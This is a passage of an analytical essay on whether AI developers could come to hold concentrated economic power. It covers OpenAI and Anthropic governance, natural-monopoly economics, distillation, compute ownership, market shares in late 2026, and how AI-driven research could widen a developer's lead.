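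The Foundation received a warrant, in addition to its shares, as a partial substitute for the old arrangement. The warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion. The warrant would therefore pay out only above a company value of around $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI describes the extra equity as significant but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the old arrangement it restores.

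The Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, has checked OpenAI's record on each. In the campaign's view, the most important concession is that directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice.

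On other matters, the directors can weigh profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain had earlier pointed out that the old operating agreement put the mission and the charter above everything else, so the mission's guaranteed priority now covers only part of the business. The campaign questions how well the nonprofit can enforce that priority even there. As of September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the campaign found no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight. OpenAI still publishes its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it instead, but has given little indication of how it would do so.

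In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The analyst Nate Elliott thinks the company has few other sources for the capital it needs (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is also a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

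A duty to balance the purpose against other interests is weaker than a duty to put it first. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of any vote. He also reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and that Anthropic has put 846.8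 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for public benefit.

These figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in total. The founders hold about 240 million each, or around 10 per cent of the company between them. Once they have given away four-fifths of their shares, they will own around 2 per cent but still cast most of the votes.

If the founders keep the pledge, that is good evidence that personal wealth is not their main aim, but it does not reduce their power. Their special share may protect the public purpose, because shareholders who wanted higher profits could not outvote them, though this protection would depend on the founders' judgement. The trust is only a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree.

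Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need more. A company with this plan has to accumulate vast resources, whatever it ultimately wants them for.

### Google and DeepSeek

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News points out that the motto was not legally binding.

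The law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to explain to ABC News how directors' duties differ in a public benefit corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors, which gives well-meaning directors a legal defence for refusing such an offer. But they could also have considered those factors and sold anyway, so the legal form doesn't ensure that directors act with good intentions.

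Google also holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, as does Amazon. If Anthropic pulled ahead of all other developers, some of the gain would go to Google, which owns a rival developer.

In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek became known for its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way. A developer that releases its weights gives up most of its power to charge for access, because customers can run the model themselves or pay the cheapest host. Open release can still serve a commercial aim by attracting engineers and customers and by forcing down American competitors' prices. But it would be a strange choice for a company that hoped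 to keep all the proceeds of AGI for itself.

### Leaders on concentration

The leaders of these companies talk openly about concentration. In a post accompanying OpenAI's IPO filing in June 2026, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). That August he told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a future in which most people had no say in how AI changed the world. He thought fear of losing control of AI could bring this about, because frightened people may give up liberty for safety.

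Wheatley takes this as a dig at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more government regulation because he considers the models dangerous. The two men disagree about which mistake would be worse, but both their companies keep their most powerful models closed. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, and Anthropic has released none.

A developer about to sell shares would make statements like these whether or not it meant them, so acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Removing the profit cap counts against OpenAI's sincerity about broad distribution, and the Anthropic founders' pledge counts in their favour as far as money is concerned. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test would come when public benefit conflicted with profit. For most of the companies' history the two have been aligned, because a better model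 both served the mission and brought in customers.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put less weight on what leaders believe. They argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI development in an economy devoted to growth, and that these incentives conflict with safety and sustainability. This would explain why developers with such different founding documents now raise money in similar ways. They also claim that building AGI in such an economy means training it to pursue exponential growth. This does not follow, because a company that wants growth can still train its model to do something else, such as write correct code.

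### Sell the model or keep it?

A developer that wants to accumulate capital can sell access to a superior model, as all the large developers do now, or keep the model to itself and use it to trade, invent or run its own businesses.

Suppose a developer has 100 blocks of chips for a year and cannot get more. Customers will pay $10 million for a year's use of its model on one block, so selling everything brings in $1 billion. If the developer ran its own drug-design and trading projects instead, it would make an average of $8 million a block after its other costs, or $800 million in total, so it should sell. Then suppose a rival releases a model that is nearly as good, and the price falls to $6 million. Selling everything would now bring in only $600 million, so the developer should use the chips itself, provided its projects still earn as much. The projects may earn less, since competitors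 could use the rival's model for the same work.

The developer usually does best by keeping some blocks and selling the rest. Suppose it could earn $15 million a block on its best 20 blocks of projects and $6.25 million on each of the other 80, which still averages $8 million across all 100. At a price of $10 million, it should keep 20 blocks and sell 80, making $1.1 billion, which is more than it would make by selling or keeping everything. At $6 million, it should keep all 100.

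Customers can often outbid the developer because they have complementary assets, the other things needed to make money from an invention. A pharmaceutical company already has laboratories, clinical trials under way and a sales force, so a block might be worth $15 million to it and only $8 million to a developer without them. At any price in between, both gain from a sale. AGI would narrow the gap because it could do the regulatory paperwork and much of the selling, but it could not by itself supply patients for a trial or a licence to run a bank.

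Financial trading is different because a fund profits by predicting prices slightly better than everyone else. If a hundred funds buy the same predictions, they compete the profit away, so none of them will pay much for the service. A developer whose model was good at predicting prices would earn more by keeping the predictions to itself or selling them to a single buyer.

Selling also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the outputs, a method called distillation. In the first version of the example, selling everything earned $200 million more than keeping everything. Keeping everything would be better if selling also let rivals catch up sooner and this cost the developer more than $200 million in later profits. A developer may also want the capacity for its own AI research, which becomes a more attractive use as the models get better at research.

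### Entering customers' markets

Developers have started to move into related businesses. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool that competes with Cursor, whose maker was buying access to Anthropic's models. That June, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion.

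Alphabet has gone further with Isomorphic Labs, a subsidiary that uses AI to design drugs. Eli Lilly and Novartis pay it upfront fees and more if the drugs reach agreed milestones, and Novartis widened its agreement in 2025. These deals give Alphabet a share in discoveries, but it still relies on partners to run trials and sell medicines.

Coding tools and devices are mostly ways to sell models more directly to the final user. They can hurt a customer badly, and Windsurf's case shows that a developer will refuse to supply a company it thinks a rival is acquiring. But none of these developers has withdrawn its general-purpose models from sale to run other industries itself. The main commercial effect of OpenAI's rewritten deal with Microsoft is instead to let OpenAI sell in more places.

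### Other motives

Money is not the only motive. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins for anyone to use, and two of its scientists shared a Nobel Prize for the system that predicted them. Science and prestige explain the release better than profit does, though Alphabet also founded Isomorphic Labs to make money from similar work. National policy matters too. The Chinese government encourages open-source AI, and Kreps suggests that competition from China could lead American developers to rethink some of their models' guardrails.

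Anthropic gives safety as a central reason for its work. This may strengthen the first link in the economic argument rather than weaken it. Staying ahead of rivals takes money and chips, and a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless has a reason to stay ahead for as long as they exist, whereas an investor who has made a fortune can sell and leave.

The phrase "pursued for capital accumulation" describes Alphabet fairly well, as it would any large listed company, though Alphabet also has some real scientific ambition. It described OpenAI's founding purpose poorly but fits the company better now. OpenAI began accumulating capital as a means to build AGI, and its outside shareholders now have an unlimited claim on the results, although a nonprofit still appoints the board. At Anthropic, accumulation seems to be more a means to the founders' ends, and the worry is more about how much control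 they keep than how rich they become. The phrase fits DeepSeek least well, judging by its open releases, but Liang is not obliged to explain his aims publicly.

The first link therefore holds in its weak form for the three American developers. They act as if they wanted to accumulate resources, and would probably do so under any of the motives their leaders profess. Nothing they have done so far suggests that they would rather keep a superior model to themselves than sell it, but their customers have been able to buy from competitors.

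## Do economies of scale leave room for only one developer?

A developer that wants to accumulate resources has to get ahead of the others, and the cost structure of AI might be enough to put one developer ahead permanently. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running it for one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Local water supply is a standard example, because a second network of pipes would double the cost without bringing anyone more water. Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue in *Concentrating intelligence* that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, may move towards natural monopoly.

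### Training costs and price competition

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and 50 cents to run for every million tokens it processes. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and developers bill by the million.) A developer that sells 10 billion million-token units over the model's life has to recover $1 of training cost on each, so its average cost is $1.50 a unit. If it sells 100 billion units, the training cost falls to 10 cents a unit and the average cost to 60 cents. At a price of 61 cents, the larger developer earns 1 cent a unit, while the smaller one loses 89 cents.

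Suppose two developers have each spent $10 billion on equally good models, customers always choose the cheaper one, and total demand is 100 billion units whatever the price. If they split the market, each needs 70 cents a unit to break even. But a developer that cut its price to 69 cents would win every customer and collect $19 billion above its running costs, instead of $10 billion. Its rival would then go to 68 cents. Both have already spent the training money, so selling at any price above the running cost of 50 cents a unit is better than selling nothing. They therefore undercut each other until the price falls to 50 cents, and neither recovers any of its $10 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A company that expects this outcome will not train a second, equally good model, so the first developer remains alone in the market.

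In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the real market was close to Bertrand competition, since many observers believed that developers' prices barely covered their running costs. This competition had not produced a monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but little more than a year later 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

The example leaves out two things that keep prices up. Real models differ, so a company that prefers one for programming will not switch to save a cent. Chips are also scarce, and a developer with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it could not serve the customers it won. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts for business customers that have used up the tokens they bought, while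 OpenAI is more flexible. If their models were interchangeable and chips were plentiful, Anthropic could not do this without losing customers to OpenAI.

The number of developers that can survive depends on how much customers pay in total above running costs. If they pay $35 billion above those costs and a competitive model costs $10 billion to develop, there is room for three developers. If the development cost triples and customers pay no more, there is room for one. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs increasingly push the industry towards natural monopoly, while market growth offsets this. They could not tell whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

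So far the market for AI has probably grown faster than spending on computing for frontier models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that this computing spending roughly tripled each year over 15 years, which would multiply it by about 30 in three years. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts businesses' spending on using AI at $177 billion a year. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the comparable figure for 2023 as $1.7 billion, so businesses' spending rose about a hundredfold in three years.

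Slower sales growth could reduce the number of developers the market can support. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by American businesses tracked through the payments company Ramp rose only 1.65 per cent in October 2026, which would compound to about 22 per cent a year. If that rate continued while training costs kept tripling, the market would soon support fewer developers. One month is little evidence, but the pressure towards monopoly depends on how fast sales grow as well as on technology.

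### Tipping and scarce inputs

Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning that one model can serve many markets, such as copyediting, checking code and planning holidays. A rival that sells only legal advice must compete with a general model whose owner spreads the training cost over many uses. Adapting a model to a particular field adds a much smaller fixed cost.

Korinek and Vipra worry that the market may tip, as many markets for digital platforms did in the 2000s. In those markets a first mover attracted a crowd of competitors, most of them lost money for years, and one or a few survivors then earned monopoly profits. The survivor was not always the first mover. Four forces drove the process:

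- economies of scale and scope
- network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it
- feedback from user data, which improves the product and attracts more users
- customers' reluctance to switch

AI shares the first and the last of these. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User data helps developers improve their models but is not the main reason models get better. Korinek and Vipra add a force that platforms did not have. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and this could matter more than the other four forces together.

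New developers also need chips, data and skilled staff, all of which are scarce. These shortages reinforce one another, since engineers prefer to work where chips are plentiful, and a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that only a few companies can afford to train models at the frontier. But Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models in the world. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone prepared to spend enough can enter. High costs protect incumbents from start-ups, but do little to protect them from billionaires, large technology companies or governments.

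### Markets for data

Joshua Gans, who analysed the jungle economy, has also studied whether data protects incumbents. His *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between markets for training data, input data and the AI's predictions. For example, a company that wanted to predict which hospital patients will need readmission would train its system on old records. The system would then need each new patient's chart as input, and the hospital would buy the prediction.

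Training data mainly determines who can enter the market, while input data mainly determines how well existing firms can compete. In the market for predictions, firms with better data can charge more, as an advertising platform does when it is better at matching advertisers with customers. The summary *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)* concludes that whether market power persists depends largely on whether firms can trade data with each other. An incumbent could sell a copy of its data and keep the original, but it may refuse any price because the sale would create a competitor. If incumbents do sell, rivals can buy enough data to match them, and the advantage is temporary.

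Even an incumbent that refuses to sell may not stay ahead. Korinek and Vipra cite Gans, who argues that extra data can help a lagging firm more than the leader if the value of additional data falls quickly. For example, another million records help a firm with one million far more than a firm with 100 million. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) argues that antitrust authorities should worry only about durable obstacles to rivals, and questions whether data is one. Developers can also use models to generate training data, in effect replacing data with computing. This weakens the data barrier but favors whoever has the most chips.

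### Vertical integration

A developer may also gain market power by combining with its suppliers or distributors. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail and its office software. A company in this position could refuse to supply rivals or make it hard for them to reach customers.

Integration can also lower prices. If a chip company sells chips for twice what they cost to make, and a cloud company doubles the price again, the customer pays four times the original cost. A single owner of both companies would often earn more by charging less and selling more.

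Google's recent results suggest that integration does not guarantee success. 岳 reports that Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21 per cent to 9 per cent in the year to September 2026. Its share of consumers rose, perhaps because its other products already reached so many of them.

### Firm size after AGI

Outside AI, firms usually stop growing long before they own everything, partly because large organisations are hard to run. A manager may hide bad news from the head office, and a division may fight for a budget it does not need. Economists call these principal-agent problems, and they arise because the people doing the work have different interests from the people they work for.

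Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AGI would remove most of these problems. Copies of one system would have the same values, so they could ask each other for information and trust the answers. If the system also served a single owner faithfully, much less would offset economies of scale, and companies would grow far larger. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, and added that an AI project would lose fewer secrets because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

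Dai also thought that mergers would become more efficient. Suppose an engine costs $100 to make and a monopolist sells it to a car company for $150. The car company raises its prices and sells fewer cars. After a merger, the engine division could charge the car division $100, and the combined firm would sell more cars and make more money. Human companies lose some of this gain to internal politics, but copies of a single AI would avoid this.

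Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that copies with the same values would still know different things. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he disagreed with it. Explaining such a plan might take just as much effort when everyone wants it to succeed. Dai answered that a merged company could run each division almost as a separate firm and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were a significantly larger problem than the others. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

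In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine the problem Shah raised. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it cannot be passed on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection to central planning, because it can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use and lets the headquarters process far more data.

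Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to put effort into them, because they would keep something if the partnership ended. Headquarters can make the same effort more productive by directing both cafés together. The model calls this multiplier λ (lambda), so λ = 1.5 means a gain of 50 per cent. The fraction of the value that a manager could produce without headquarters is α (alpha). Central ownership is better whenever

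λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could produce a fifth of the value on their own, α is 0.2, and coordination has to raise productivity by more than 60 per cent to guarantee that central ownership is better. But if managers cannot pass their knowledge on to headquarters, which is the case Hayek described, headquarters cannot achieve these gains and the managers should own the cafés.

If there are many cafés, headquarters may also be unable to process information from all of them. In the version with 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can process information from every café, but about 2.4 if it can process only half. AI therefore favours central ownership both by making local knowledge transferable and by increasing the number of sites one headquarters can handle.

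Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with examples from American retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that the model describes a real possibility.

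Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons for keeping some decisions local. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth at every step, because a signal can take more than 20 minutes each way. Rare situations may provide too little data to learn from, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would be more accurate. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

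All this is evidence that firms would grow, but not that those firms would be AI developers. Walmart gained far more from using its satellite network to sell groceries than a supplier would have gained from selling it the equipment. If every company can rent the same AGI, banks, retailers and manufacturers can all use it to manage larger organisations. A developer has a special advantage only if it keeps a better system for itself or can enter those businesses and beat the companies already there.

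AI might even make some firms smaller. Companies do work in-house partly because finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and checking the result takes time and money. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Shahidi's work on how AI agents could change search, contracting and matching between firms. If agents make outside contracts as easy as internal orders, a small company can buy what it needs from many others and has less reason to merge with them. Dai's argument is about the cost of coordination inside firms, but how a fall in that cost affects firm size also depends on how much the cost of dealing with outsiders falls.

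### Market shares in late 2026

Anthropic leads in sales of model access to businesses, and its lead is growing. It has 55 per cent of this market, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, according to Menlo's estimates and its survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The market was already concentrated a year earlier, when it was equivalent to one with about three and a half equal firms. It is now equivalent to one with about two and a half. (This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the firms' shares.) Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69 per cent of everything businesses spend on using AI, up from 50 per cent in 2025.

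Other measures put OpenAI first. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Among consumers, *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026) uses counts of active users from the analytics company Sensor Tower.

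| What the share measures | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model access, September 2026 | 31% | 9% | 55% | 岳 |
| Companies' main agent platform, August 2026 | 33% | 24% | 11% | Marshall |
| Chatbot users, June 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Monavista Daily |

The spending figures give large customers more weight, while Marshall's survey counts each company once, which may explain part of the difference. A company can also buy Anthropic's models and run them on another firm's platform. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so independent confirmation of Menlo's figures would be useful.

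Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell below half for the first time in 2026, although it still had more than a billion users a month. The share counts a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini as two users. ChatGPT is much further ahead by number of visits, with more than four-fifths of all sessions across six chatbots in September, according to *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026). Many people seem to have tried a competitor but kept ChatGPT as their main chatbot, as one would expect if customers are slow to switch.

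Technical leads are shorter than these figures might suggest. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held first place at some point on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of a widely used index on 28 October. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

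Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, similarly said that the most capable models win most of the spending, but that no company's lead is permanent. Anthropic could therefore gain market share for a whole year while repeatedly taking and losing the lead.

Rapid turnover also makes it harder to recover training costs. If the developer of the $10 billion model in the earlier example loses its customers to a better model after selling only 25 billion units, its average cost per unit is 90 cents instead of 60. Fast competition limits what a leader can charge, but it also drives out developers that cannot afford to train a new model every few months.

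### Open-weight models and falling prices

Customers who find the leading models too expensive can use open-weight ones. Meta, the owner of Facebook, helped establish this option when it released its Llama models in 2023. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away did not hurt its main business. Its first Llama was also too far behind the best models to sell well. A trailing developer often has more to gain from pushing down the leader's prices than from charging for its own model.

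In November 2024, the open model Llama 3.1 was roughly eight or nine months behind OpenAI's best model, judging by their scores on the LMSYS leaderboard. Llama had 1,267 points and OpenAI's model had 1,340, a gap at which people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 60 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, had 1,186, so OpenAI had gained 154 points in about 18 months. At that pace, Llama's 73-point deficit was equal to eight or nine months of progress. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are still some months behind.

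A lag of this length limits the value of a lead. A model that only one company can offer in January may have a free substitute by autumn. The leader could then charge extra only for what its newest model does better.

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, between early 2023 and late 2024. Its models also improved over that period, so the price of a given level of ability fell by at least that much.

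The average price of the tokens that businesses buy follows a different pattern, because businesses keep moving to better models. 岳 reports that the average price of open models fell by about two-thirds in a year, to 13 cents per million tokens, while closed models cost about 70 cents. The open models' share of American businesses' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. These figures imply that closed models cost about twice as much per token as open ones in 2025 and more than five times as much in 2026. They also imply that the average price of closed models hardly fell.

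Customers use open models for a growing amount of cheap work, but pay a large premium to use the best model available for their most valuable work. So they do not treat the two as close substitutes for that work. This benefits the leading developers, as long as each can keep producing a model worth the premium.

### Distillation

Rivals can also shorten a developer's lead through distillation. A company sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This lets it skip much of the long search for working methods that the stronger model's developer had to pay for, though it still needs a capable model of its own to start with and enough chips to train it.

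Suppose a developer spends two years on a model and releases it in January. If a rival needs two months to collect the model's answers and two more to train on them, it can have a similar model by May, which gives the developer a four-month lead. This method, called distillation, works only on models that a developer offers to outsiders. If the developer had used the model privately for six months before releasing it, the lead would have been ten months.

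On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor.

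Sources disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers say it was one factor among several. American officials have an interest in explaining China's progress as copying, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in playing this down. The accusations are good evidence that selling access helps rivals catch up, but not of how many months it saves them.

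The accused companies have taken little revenue directly from American developers. By 岳's figures, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba receive 79 per cent of what American businesses spend on open models, but open models account for only 4 per cent of spending on models, so the three receive about 3 per cent of the total. Their effect on prices could be larger, since customers can threaten to switch to a cheap Chinese model even if they never do.

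### Ownership of computing capacity

Computing capacity is more concentrated than technical skill, and most of it does not belong to the developers with the best-selling models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of it, and only Google among them also makes one of the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity from companies that sell competing models or own part of a competitor.

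The largest owners are still expanding. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. The $10 billion model in the earlier example would be a small addition to that spending. If economies of scale leave room for only one or two firms, those firms are more likely to be the owners of the computers than the first developer to reach AGI, unless that developer can earn enough to buy its own computers.

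### Consolidation after a bust

Concentration could also increase if AI companies fail. In *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, Smith (2025) points out that AI could work well, spread quickly and still make little profit, because competition might pass the gains on to customers. The example of the two $10 billion models shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Developers and data-centre companies that had borrowed against future profits would then be unable to repay their debts. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the largest technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

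Wheeler (2026), a former telecommunications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He compares this danger with the history of the railroads. American railroads expanded on borrowed money in the nineteenth century. A historian interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson traces most of the period's economic busts to them, including the crashes of 1873 and the 1890s. In an AI bust, a company with profits from advertising or online shopping could keep paying for research after investors had stopped funding its competitors, and could buy those competitors' chips and hire their staff cheaply.

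Some consolidation among AI developers has already happened. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of staying competitive. None was formally a takeover, so a regulator that reviewed only mergers could have missed all three.

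A bust would probably favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no comparable business outside AI. The industry would become more concentrated, but the developer with the best model might be one of the companies acquired. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also argues that consolidation after a bust could leave the owners of infrastructure in a strong position. It suggests that open-weight models could counter this, because anyone with the hardware could keep using and improving them after the companies that trained them had gone.

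## Would AI that does AI research turn a short lead into a large one?

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. At the current pace of progress, such a short lead gives a developer little time to profit from it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the same few months would matter far more if AI greatly sped up AI research. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

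If capability doubles every D months, a developer with a lead of L months has 2^(L/D) times its rival's capability. A three-month lead therefore means a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. Faster doubling widens the capability gap even if the lead stays at three months.

The actual pace is between these two. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a three-month lead means a time horizon about 1.8 times as long.

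The value of such a factor depends on how the AI is used. A company whose invoices are already processed correctly gains nothing from a model eight times as capable. In financial trading or cyberattacks, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small advantage can decide the result. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

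### The condition for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Whether it would happen depends on two opposing effects. Better AI gets more research done each month, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

Economists often summarise the balance with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as efficient does research twice as fast, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

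For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r = 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and under the formula any number of doublings would take less than 21 months in total. Physical limits would make the formula fail before then. If r = 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two years.

The value of r also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart. With r = 2, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4 after its first three months. After about 19 months, its software has improved 128-fold and its rival's 18-fold, so it is ahead by a factor of 7. With r = 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.1 over the same period.

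Even with r = 2, the rival is never more than three months behind. If both developers eventually reach the same ceiling, the rival gets there three months later and the capability gap closes. So an intelligence explosion would make the leader greatly superior, but only for a short period. To keep its position and gain what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, the leader would have to use that period to get something its rival could not also get three months later, such as ownership of most of the chips.

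Nobody knows r with any precision. Developers have added researchers and chips at the same time for years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved itself would use each improvement to make the next one, and might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that useful knowledge consists of many small improvements scattered across many organisations, which copy and trade with each other. He expected AI to speed up the whole economy, with no single project far ahead.

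So far, Hanson has been more accurate about who builds AI, since several very large companies are nearly level and depend on suppliers worldwide. But the feedback loop Yudkowsky described has proved more realistic than many people expected, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that make it.

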